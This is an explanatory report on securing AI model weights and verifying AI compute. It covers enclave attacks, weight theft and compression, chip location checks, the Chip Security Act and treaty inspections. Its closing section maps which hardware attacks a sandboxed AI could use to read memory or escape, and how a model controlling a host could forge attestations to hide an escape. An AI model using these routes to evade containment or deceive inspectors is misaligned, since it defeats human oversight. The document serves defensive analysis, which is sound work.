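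### What Anthropic says it has in place

The design paper sets out principles and doesn't describe a system in use. Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that its protections are meant to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic also excludes "sophisticated insiders", its term for people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This aim falls short of level 4 as RAND defines it.

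The report lists ten notable controls, including limits on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and a rule that only approved software may run on staff devices. None of the ten is an enclave. The list isn't complete, and Anthropic withheld some details for public safety, so the company may use enclaves that the report doesn't mention.

In its next risk report, Anthropic says that no leading AI developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic is judging its competitors' security from the outside. It also expects the problem to get harder, because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive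 as developers close off other ways of copying a model, such as training a rival on its answers.

The company aims for stronger protections than it has now. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that the company's policy recommends RAND's level 4 for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, from the same newsletter, the company also plans "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

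### Four kinds of thief

Suppose an AI company has adopted the whole design, and its encrypted weights are on a cloud company's servers. The protection it gets depends on who wants to steal them:

| Thief | Published breaks that could help | Ways round the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker | Few at first; the administrator's breaks after taking over the host machine | Stolen accounts, flaws in the approved program, unencrypted copies |
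| Cloud administrator | Foreshadow, Plundervolt, StackWarp and AMD's microcode flaw on machines without the repairs; the Milan extraction on any Milan chip | The cloud company's own key service |
| Insider with physical access | VoltPillager, the voltage attack on AMD's Secure Processor, WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail, DDRop | Disks that hold unencrypted copies |
| State | All of these, and possibly unpublished ones | Recruited staff, tampered hardware, pressure on suppliers |

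An outside hacker who takes over the hypervisor can read the weights from memory unless an enclave protects them, in which case the hacker also needs a working attack on that particular processor. A company can block most of the published attacks by requiring current firmware and refusing Milan chips. The easier routes are then through the accounts that control the key and the software inside the enclave. That software is a more serious weakness than it was when Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote their paper, because AI models can now turn patches into attacks within hours.

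Enclaves are best suited to stopping a cloud administrator, who for some AI companies works for a competitor. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to protect against corporate espionage teams covered teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which host its models. The post was written without access to Anthropic's controls or its contracts with those companies, so it doesn't establish that the protection is missing. But it identifies a problem that background checks and contracts address poorly, since the cloud company runs both. An enclave and a key server outside the cloud company's control would address it much better, as long as the administrator stays away from the hardware.

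With an administrator's help, a technician who can open the server could use TEE.fail to forge an attestation and obtain the decryption key from the key server, so the technician may not need to read any weights.

A list of the rented chips, like the one in *TEE Anchor*, would stop forgeries made with keys from other servers, but not forgeries made with keys from the rented servers.

The AI company's own researchers are another kind of insider. If they can read the unencrypted weights during training, an enclave used only for inference doesn't restrict them.

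Level 5 concerns states that give the theft top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a group working to make that level achievable, compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The equipment for TEE.fail would cost a millionth of that budget. A state could also recruit both the technician and the administrator, or tamper with chips before delivery. Current enclaves might slow such an attacker, but no published evidence suggests they would stop one.

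### A terabyte and a 32-byte key

The size of the weights is an advantage for the defender. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

Copying a terabyte takes about 32 years at 1 kilobyte per second and about 12 days at 1 megabyte per second. Copying a 32-byte key takes about 0.03 seconds even at the slower speed.

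Interrupt Injection and Telescope are even slower, and HyperTheft's substitutes worked only for small models. Slow leaks therefore threaten a large model mainly by exposing its encryption key, because encryption reduces what a thief must extract through the leak from a terabyte of weights to a 32-byte key.

The key is useless without the encrypted weights. A cloud administrator already has them on the company's disks. An outside hacker has to copy them, which may not be hard, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a company can store encrypted weights with less protection than the enclave gets, for example in ordinary cloud storage. That is sensible only while the key stays secret. If a thief copies the encrypted file and later obtains its key, changing the key won't protect that copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that future advances in breaking encryption could also expose copies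 stolen earlier.

### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on how much data can leave a data centre also protects weights, and this protection depends only on the equipment that enforces the limit, not on the enclave, the processor or the operating system. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave the building over the network, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way, whatever flaw they used.

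Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. Unusual amounts of outgoing data can alert its security staff, who can then block the traffic. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into most of its systems would find it very difficult to copy a model before someone noticed.

Customers' needs determine how low a limit on outgoing data can be. If a service sends each of its million users ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, it has to send out about 30 gigabytes a day. A thief who managed to use that whole allowance would need about 33 days to remove a terabyte.

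Thieves can shorten the theft by compressing the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could compress it by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, reducing a theft from months to days. In the example, even 16-fold compression would cut 33 days to about two.

The difference matters because a longer theft gives the defender more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues assume the same probability of detection, p, on each of the T days that a theft lasts:

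chance of escaping detection = (1 − p)^T

If p, the daily probability of detection, is 5 per cent, a thief who needs 33 days escapes detection about 18 per cent of the time, and one who needs two days escapes about 90 per cent of the time. Keeping p constant is a simplification, since a careful thief would send less data each day to attract less attention. But the example shows why a limit that looks safe for the full weights may be too high for compressed ones.

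Defenders can also use compression. Ordinary text compresses well, so a company could compress its model's answers before sending them out and set a lower limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes that the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker one, which would write the full replies for users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only if it answers an incoming request, and checking outgoing messages for hidden data.

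Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. They would keep the weights in separate networks with no outside connection, and would remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. They concede that a limit works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. That condition is easier to meet for a model that a company uses only for its own research, their main case, than for a chatbot with millions of users. Isolating the networks also makes training across several sites difficult, because large amounts of data would have to be moved between them on encrypted disks.

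A limit on how much data can leave over the network doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. It also doesn't stop an encryption key from leaving, because a key is only 32 bytes and no useful service can set its limit below that. If the company keeps encrypted copies of the weights in ordinary cloud storage that the limit doesn't cover, a thief can take the terabyte of encrypted weights from there and only the key from the protected machine. The limit therefore has to cover the encrypted copies too.

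### One layer among several

Supporters of enclaves don't claim that an enclave is enough by itself. Irregular describes confidential computing as one part of a larger security system. On this view, an attack that requires physical access to the server and an administrator's password is a tolerable weakness, because other measures protect the server room and the password.

The best argument for this view is that an enclave reduces how many people the AI company must trust. At a cloud company, for example, 500 engineers might be able to get administrator access and 40 technicians might be able to open the servers. Without an enclave, any one of those engineers could copy the weights without help, and so could a hacker who stole one of their passwords. With an enclave and up-to-date security patches, an engineer would need either an unpublished flaw or a technician's help, and involving a second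 person raises the risk of discovery.

The AI company also has to trust some new people, including the chip maker, whoever writes the loader, and whoever runs the key server. But there are fewer of them, and the company can choose some of them itself.

Multiple layers of security help only if one failure doesn't undo the others. A forged attestation can undo several at once, because the key server accepts it as proof that the hardware, firmware and program are all sound. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load a model. A company could also require a second employee's approval, as Anthropic already does for access to weights. A forger would then have to use the attestation during a planned start-up or persuade two people that an unexpected request was genuine.

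Someone can steal access to a model without taking its weights. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained an access key and could use several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and they never reached the weights. An enclave would not have stopped them, because it would have processed their requests like any others.

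Thiergart and colleagues also treat enclaves as one layer, but they want stronger ones than today's. They note that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the CPU's enclave, and they want AI chips that can independently block the CPU's access. They also want tamper protection around the parts of the chip that hold unencrypted data, and would place the machines in facilities built to the standards for handling secret intelligence. They aim to make level 5 achievable in 2028 or 2029. Because new chip features take years to develop, they urge AI companies to negotiate with chip makers while the designs can still change.

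## Enclaves in plans to verify and limit AI computing

Compute governance means regulating AI by tracking, verifying or limiting the chips it runs on. Governments already restrict sales of the most powerful chips, but after delivery they have few ways to check where a chip is or what it computes. Several proposals would build a way to prove these things into the chip, or make the chip stop working when its owner breaks a rule.

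An AI company can keep its weights in a data centre it trusts, but an inspector has to rely on chips that the inspected party owns and may hold for years. That party may be a state with its own laboratories. The enclaves in these proposals therefore have to withstand the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

### Location checks

A smuggler can order chips for a data centre in one country and resell them in another that American export rules exclude. One way to catch this is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

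greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. An answer after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip 6,000 kilometres away or from a nearby one with a slow connection. The checker therefore needs a server fairly close to every permitted site. The timing has to be very precise near a border. Hanoi, for example, is only about 150 kilometres from China.

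A chip's owner can delay its answer but can't make it arrive faster than light, so changing the timing can only make the chip look farther away. This holds as long as the chip signs each answer with its own secret key. Someone who had copied the key could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. None of the attacks described so far extracted such a key from an Nvidia GPU.

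Nvidia has developed software that works on this principle. According to TechInformed, citing Reuters, the optional program estimates which country a chip is in from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, and builds on the GPUs' confidential computing features. Nvidia announced the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, mainly as a way for customers to monitor power use, temperature and faults. Customers would install it themselves, and it could not change a GPU's settings. Nvidia also said its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

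The service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). According to Nvidia's technical description, the GPU supplies signed measurements of its state, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values daily or on request. This check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper chips, including the H100, can report their condition through the service but cannot use its attestation. Nvidia does not explain in the description how the service determines a GPU's location.

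On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. Customers can use the service to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the US Commerce Department. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, while Nvidia's own cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that the company had opposed tighter controls.

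A smuggler has no reason to install the software. It mainly helps honest customers prove that they still have their chips. Investigators can also look into chips that stop reporting, but they need a list of the chips that should report, and the new rule covers only one kind of buyer. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

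### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would legally require checks against smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The original text (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips sold abroad.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from Rep. Huizenga's office. The revision is much more flexible. It gives the department a year and permits several methods, including timed location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee also accepted certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips.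 The department could therefore apply the law without requiring any chip to report its own location.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds two weaknesses in the bill's revised text. The first is that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and a buyer who knows the date can rearrange the evidence. The second is the long deadlines. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, up to two more to do so. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic rule might not apply until December 2027, and any stronger requirements might not apply until December 2030. Rehman has no legal training, but the wording quoted from the bill supports both points.

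The bill would also require companies to report failed checks and signs of tampering, including attempts to falsify a location. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts the required spending at $12 million up to 2031, or roughly $2 million a year, which would not pay for many government inspectors.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

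The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location features could make chips less secure. Earlier attacks partly support this objection. Intel's energy meter and voltage control were also useful features, but the PLATYPUS attack used the meter to steal keys from enclaves, and Plundervolt used the voltage control to do the same.

By early December the Chip Security Act was one of three bills that lawmakers were considering for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed and treats another measure, an 18-month ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, as the centrepiece. Congress had not yet passed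 the package, and it was unclear whether the final text would include the Chip Security Act or in what form.

### Licences that expire and rules built into chips

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Under a proposal called offline licensing, a chip would work only while it had a valid licence. A regulator would sign each licence, a small file that names one chip and permits a certain amount of computing. The chip would check the signature, count its operations and stop at the limit until its owner loaded another licence. It would need no network connection, because a technician could load the file by hand.

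For a chip that carries out 10¹⁵ operations a second, a licence for 10²¹ operations would last

10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

If a shipment disappeared, the regulator would stop issuing licences for those chips, and they would become useless within days even if nobody found them. But honest owners would also depend on the regulator for as long as they used their chips. The licence is in effect a kill switch, and Nvidia emphasises that its chips don't have one.

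The signature check and the counter would be inside hardware that the owner controls. Buhren and Krachenfels's team used a brief drop in voltage to make AMD's Secure Processor accept a false key, and the licence check would face the same kind of attack. A careful design can delay such attacks, as Microsoft's design for the Xbox One did for years.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let a chip enforce more complicated rules. The design adds a security processor that monitors the AI chip's work and the data going in and out, and it puts the processor and the chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The parties to an agreement could load a rule, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, into the security processor and replace it later by an agreed procedure. The security processor could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed the rule, or block work that broke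 it.

Both proposals need new hardware. Gloria Z notes that research on such mechanisms stresses how long hardware takes to develop, and instead considers confidential virtual machines, which companies can already buy.

### Declared workloads under a treaty

Gloria Z's study comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The study starts from a comparison with nuclear inspections. AI companies would declare what their chips compute, just as states declare their nuclear sites and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A declaration might record that a specific server used model M at a specific time to produce a given output from a given input. It would contain fingerprints in place of the data, so that inspectors would not see the data itself.

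An inspector then has to establish that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that no computing has gone undeclared. Enclaves can help with the first two. A program inside a confidential virtual machine could run only approved models, apply safety filters and log each use, and an attestation would show that this program had started. Cryptographic proofs could show which model produced an output, but Gloria Z says that they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude.

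Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use enclaves to assure users that nobody can read their requests to an AI model. Gloria Z hopes inspectors could build on this, because companies would develop much of the system for their own profit. However, the same study acknowledges that a company selling private AI gains little from protecting it against a state.

An attestation also covers only one virtual machine. The operator can run a forbidden program in another one alongside it, and neither machine can detect the other. An inspector could therefore receive a perfect set of attestations from a data centre that uses some of its chips for something else.

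### What one stolen key could do

Suppose a state declares 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each, 10,000 GPUs in all, and every server signs its own declarations. If the state extracts the attestation key from one server, it can use that server for secret training while an ordinary computer signs declarations that the server is answering customers' questions. The signatures are valid, and the attestations show the latest firmware.

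Eight hidden GPUs would not matter much, but if the inspectors don't check which chip signed each declaration, the state can use the same key to sign for all 1,250 servers. To prevent this, inspectors can keep a list of chip identifiers, as in *TEE Anchor*, and accept only one set of declarations from each chip. The state then has to extract a key from every server it wants to hide.

That would take a lot of work, but not too much for a state. Buhren and Krachenfels's team needed less than four hours to prepare one machine for its voltage attack. At four hours each, 1,250 machines would take 5,000 hours, or about a month for 30 people. The attack worked on older AMD chips, and a newer design might take longer.

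A chip maker's master key would do far more damage, because its holder could certify keys for chips that don't exist. A state with jurisdiction over the chip maker might not need to steal the key.

If inspectors discover that the state has extracted a chip's key but don't know when, they can't rely on any declaration the chip has signed since it left the factory. Revoking the key protects only later declarations.

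Recomputation would limit the damage. Inspectors pick some declared workloads at random and run them again on another machine, which could be a confidential virtual machine so that the model and the users' data stay private. A stolen key doesn't help an operator pass this check, because a valid signature can't make a false output match the recomputed one. Recomputation also makes it harder to overstate the work, because to account for a full day of a server's computing, the operator has to declare a full day of real work and do it somewhere. However, recomputation can't reveal work that the operator never declared.

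### One per cent of a data centre

Gloria Z estimates how much an undeclared share of a data centre could achieve. Take 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, and suppose that the operator hides 1 per cent of their computing:

100 GPUs × 10¹⁵ operations a second = 10¹⁷ operations a second

A treaty that MIRI has drafted includes a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The hidden share would reach it in

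10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls the calculation rough. Real training rarely reaches a chip's peak speed, and at 40 per cent of peak the run would take about 290 days. But a site with 100,000 GPUs that hid 1 per cent could finish in 12 days at peak speed. To ensure that hidden work at the smaller site took at least a year, even at peak speed, inspectors would have to limit the undeclared share to about 0.3 per cent.

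Inspectors could try to account for every operation using the performance counters already built into chips. Gloria Z warns that these counters are a side channel too. The CounterSEVeillance attacks used them to extract secrets from confidential virtual machines, so readings that help an inspector could also expose the customers the enclave protects. The chip's owner may also be able to interfere with the counters, because they are on the chip.

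### Hardware that outsiders cannot audit

The study sorts the problems by how hard they are to solve. Bugs, outdated firmware and settings that the fingerprint leaves out are common throughout computing, and engineers know how to deal with them. Other problems have known solutions that need money and cooperation, such as building identical programs from source code or accepting slower chips that leak less. Gloria Z sees no settled design for reliably putting a tight limit on undeclared computing, or for removing the need to trust the companies that create and certify the chips' keys.

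Outsiders cannot audit the hardware. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem, and it underlies the problem of keys. An attestation is only as good as the chip's isolation, its encryption and the way its maker handled the keys, and users can't inspect any of these. A treaty could send auditors to the chip makers, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditors. Asad and colleagues say that AMD's enclave design replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

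A cloud customer such as a hospital may accept that, because AMD has little reason to spy on it. A rival state can't assume that an American company has not kept copies of the keys, hidden a backdoor or yielded to its own government. Gloria Z thinks relying only on chip makers from one country would probably be unacceptable.

Publishing chip designs would help, because experts from any country could check them for mistakes. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the part of a chip that holds its root of trust, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. But experts cannot easily check that a factory followed the design exactly, because a small change in the silicon is very hard to find.

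Openness also doesn't fix known weaknesses, such as the one in memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited. Governments that want chips without this weakness have to persuade a manufacturer to make them and accept that the chips will be slower.

Rival states could also divide the power to issue keys. Each would supply its own key for every chip, and an attestation would be valid only if signed with both. Neither government could then fake attestations for nonexistent chips without the other's help. The scheme would protect much less well against a hostile owner, because both keys would be in the same chip and an owner who broke into it might get both at once.

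Gloria Z mentions another possibility, the physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's secret from tiny random differences from manufacture. The chip maker doesn't choose the secret or burn it in, so it has no copy to lose or hand over. Someone still has to record which chips are genuine, and an attack that reads the secret while the chip is using it would still work.

### Seals and inspections

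Tamper evidence means that someone who opens a device leaves a visible trace. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals for this. Some enclosures also erase the keys inside when someone breaks in, as IBM's 4758 did, so the intruder can't steal them.

To stop attacks like TEE.fail, an enclosure would have to surround the memory and its wiring as well as the processor. But technicians regularly replace failed memory modules, so either an inspector would have to attend each repair or the owner would have to throw away the whole sealed unit. GPUs are easier to enclose because their memory is in the same package as the processor, but Nvidia's confidential mode still relies on a CPU with ordinary memory modules.

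The owner also has years to practise, so a seal that deters a technician with one night in a server room may not deter a well-funded laboratory. A state could buy the same sealed units through a front company, ruin dozens of them while learning to open one without leaving a trace, and then use the method on the units that inspectors check.

Inspectors who visit a site can count chips, compare serial numbers with a list and examine seals. They can't see what a chip computed last month, or whether someone extracted its key before removing the equipment. Visits therefore detect missing chips well but forged declarations poorly. They also work much better unannounced, and Rehman criticizes the audits in the Chip Security Act on this point. Rehman adds that the bill allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Inspectors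 under a later treaty would need such a record to know what to count.

### Signals from outside the chip

Inspectors can collect some evidence that does not depend on the chip's keys. They can meter the electricity entering a data centre, and training a model produces different patterns of power use and network traffic from using it to answer questions. An operator with a stolen key can sign a false declaration, but the data centre still uses the electricity that the real work needs.

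Inspectors may not be able to predict the site's power use precisely enough to detect the hidden work. If each GPU uses about a kilowatt, including cooling, the site with 10,000 GPUs draws about 10 megawatts, and the hidden 1 per cent accounts for about 100 kilowatts. If inspectors can predict the site's power from its declarations only to within 3 per cent, or 300 kilowatts, the hidden work is smaller than the error. Measuring for months helps if the errors are random and average out, but not if the inspectors' model of the site is always 3 per cent too high. Gloria Z is unsure how fine-grained such signals can be.

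The inspectors should also own the energy meter, because Intel deliberately made its processors' own energy readings less precise after the PLATYPUS attack, and the owner of a processor could falsify whatever its software reports.

Network traffic may be easier to use because inspectors can physically limit it. Servers training a large model together must exchange data constantly, while servers answering questions need much less contact. If the cables between the servers can't carry enough data for training, the operator has to install new ones, which inspectors could find. Gloria Z gives cables as an example of a physical limit that holds even if somebody breaks the security rules.

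Inspectors could also test what a GPU has in its memory by asking for a calculation on a randomly chosen part of the declared model and allowing very little time for the answer. Suppose the declared model fills 80 gigabytes of a GPU's memory and the operator has replaced it with a secret one. Loading 80 gigabytes over a link that carries 64 gigabytes a second takes 1.25 seconds, so a GPU that has to answer within a twentieth of a second can't reload the whole model first. The operator might load only the part needed for the calculation, so each calculation has to use enough of the model that loading that part would also take too long.

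Each of these tests has gaps, but Gloria Z argues that they work together. To hide a training run, an operator has to keep its declarations, electricity use, network traffic and answers to surprise questions consistent for months. Researchers have tried some enclave-based verification methods on small models inside a CPU's enclave, but not yet on leading models in working data centres.

### When costly or detectable cheating is enough

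These plans can meet their supporters' aims even if the hardware can be broken. In a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the chair of the House select committee on China said the Chip Security Act would "make it harder to steal from us". Nuclear safeguards have a similarly limited aim. Inspectors can't physically prevent a state from diverting nuclear material, but they try to detect the diversion in time for other states to react.

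Random checks show how strong this argument can be. Suppose that 1 per cent of a site's computing is undeclared and that each surprise check examines one GPU at one random moment. The chance that the operator gets through n checks is

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ

After 300 checks, the chance that inspectors have missed the hidden training run is about 5 per cent. The run needs 116 days, so 300 checks is fewer than three a day. A 95 per cent chance of being caught before finishing a forbidden project would deter many governments, even though each check on its own would probably find nothing.

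The calculation assumes that checking a cheating GPU reveals the cheating. If inspectors check by reading an attestation and the operator can forge attestations, the GPU will pass all 300 checks, and more checks would not help. A memory test, a physical visit or a power meter can fail too, but a stolen key doesn't defeat them all at once. The calculation also covers only chips that the inspectors know about, not those in an undeclared data centre.

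Imperfect hardware may be enough against commercial smugglers, who want a profit and have to move many chips. A moderate risk of prosecution on each shipment can make the business unattractive. Imperfect hardware may also be enough for a government that regulates companies at home, because the government can send inspectors without warning and fine the company, and employees can report what they see.

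The conditions are harder to meet between rival states. The forbidden project has to be large or slow enough for inspectors to find it before it ends, and other governments have to be willing to act on the findings. Late discovery is less useful than in the nuclear case because inspectors can demand diverted plutonium back, but a finished model is a file, and the state can keep a copy anywhere.

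## Physical isolation of an AI that may itself attack

A contained AI would attack an enclave from inside, unlike thieves, cloud operators and states, which attack from outside. It may be able to run programs on the machine that holds it, but it can't open the case, so only some of the published attacks would help it.

### Keeping people out and keeping a program in

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. The confinement problem is how to ensure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. The owner has the opposite worry, that the customer might copy the program or read private data inside it. Lampson mentioned this worry but set it aside.

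Enclaves address the owner's worry by stopping the host from reading or changing the program and its data, but they don't limit what the program sends out. A program in a confidential virtual machine can use any network connection or disk that the host provides. Containing an AI is closer to the customer's problem, because the AI is the program that nobody fully trusts.

Enclave designers assume that the hypervisor is hostile, but containment relies on it to control what memory, disks and connections the AI gets. Lampson's rules likewise depend on a trustworthy "supervisor", the software that runs the machine.

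Putting an AI in an enclave can make it harder to contain. The host can still shut the machine down or cut its connections, but it can't read the memory to see what the AI's programs are doing. Attestation doesn't help much, because it covers only the software at launch. Nvidia's confidential mode also switches off tools that record activity on the GPU. An AI company can build its own monitoring into the program inside the enclave, but a cloud operator or regulator then has to rely on what that program reports. An attack like TDXRay, which lets an operator read prompts from an encrypted virtual machine, would help someone trying to monitor the AI.

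"Containment" can mean protecting a model from attackers or restraining the model itself. A definition quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies the word mainly to information security, meaning control over who can access a model, and then extends it to containing an AI that acts on its own. Some measures do both, such as a limit on outgoing data, which slows a thief copying the weights and an AI trying to copy itself. Isolated storage for the weights, one of the definition's examples, stops a thief from reaching the file but doesn't restrain a copy that is already running.

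### What the containment literature assumed

A small literature on containing AI appeared in the 2010s, before any AI system could plausibly attack a computer on its own. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. It concluded that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined the AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol to make confinement more secure.

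Much of this early work was about what the AI might say to its keepers. One proposal allowed the AI only a few yes-or-no answers, in shuffled order, so that it could not use them to manipulate anyone. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), essentially nobody had worked on how to stop an AI from hacking its way to the internet. Earlier authors had generally assumed a superintelligent AI that could carry out any attack possible in theory, so only a container with a strong theoretical guarantee would hold it.

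Babcock and colleagues looked at the products people use to isolate programs, such as virtual machines. Every major product they checked had had a critical flaw in the previous two years, and new flaws were appearing fast enough to suggest that many remained. They were particularly worried about GPUs, because GPU drivers are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. They also thought a technically skilled AI might find surprising side channels or send messages through its own power use. Their earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), discussed Rowhammer (the memory fault behind GPUHammer) and side channels between programs that share a machine.

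Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by how much they would hinder research:

| Level | Cost to researchers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Little; simple and convenient | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Modest; within the same order of magnitude | Specialised hardware, simulating the processor instruction by instruction |
| Heavy | Very high | A few yes-or-no answers, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

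They expected light containment to fail against a superintelligent AI. They also expected companies racing one another to reject heavy containment, because any company that used it would fall behind. They saw containment as a way to test an AI while researchers made it safe by other means, not as a lasting solution.

Others were more pessimistic. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a general view among researchers that nobody can confine a powerful AI permanently. It also discusses a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no program can solve the containment problem in every case. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a given program would harm people. Someone could add a harmful step to the end of any program. The combined program would do harm only if the original finished, so the checker's answer would reveal whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936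 that no program can determine this for every program, so such a checker can't exist.

The proof has little bearing on any particular container, because it rules out only a method that judges every possible program correctly. A guard can still refuse programs it can't judge, or isolate every program. Lampson had already pointed out that total isolation, in which a program calls nothing outside itself, is enough to confine it. He rejected this approach because a program that can't even get a file from the operating system is of little use.

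### Breaks that work from inside

A language model that only produces text doesn't choose the processor's instructions. The chips carry out much the same multiplications whatever it writes. To attack a processor, an AI needs somewhere to run its own programs, which AI companies often provide as a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation.

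The published breaks differ in how useful they would be to an AI in a sandbox:

| What the attacker needs | Breaks | Use to a contained AI |
|---|---|---|
| A program or virtual machine on the same hardware | Spectre, Meltdown, Foreshadow, Downfall, Interrupt Injection, *Rain*, GPUHammer | Possible if the AI can run programs and the machine is vulnerable |
| Control of the host's software | Plundervolt, StackWarp, AMD's microcode flaw, the Milan extraction, TDXRay | Only after the AI has taken over the host |
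| Someone at the hardware | VoltPillager, the voltage attack on AMD's Secure Processor, WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail, DDRop | None without a helper |

Most of the attacks that require only running a program let the attacker read memory. This can give an AI what it needs to escape, though it is not itself an escape. Interrupt Injection took minutes to find a scrambled password, while *Rain* and the attack on Cloudflare ran for hours. An agent that works on a task for days has time for any of these attacks. AI systems can already adapt published attacks of this kind to unfamiliar chips.

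Rowhammer changes memory instead of reading it, which brings an attacker closer to escaping. In 2015 researchers at Google used it to give an ordinary program control of the operating system.

Repairs protect better when a company is containing an AI than when a tenant is using an enclave. A company that contains an AI on its own machines can trust its hypervisor, which an enclave's tenant can't, so it can fully rely on defences like the one that protected Amazon's customers against *Rain*. The company can also accept a much slower processor for the sandbox than for the model. If the AI only edits documents and runs short programs in the sandbox, a simple chip without speculative execution might be fast enough.

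Attacks that need control of the host's software would not help an AI escape its sandbox, because an AI with that control has already escaped. They could, however, help it hide the escape. An AI that controlled a server with a Milan chip could, in principle, extract the root secret and sign a false attestation that the approved software was running. An inspector in another country would then have no reason to be alarmed, although someone standing next to the machine could still turn it off.

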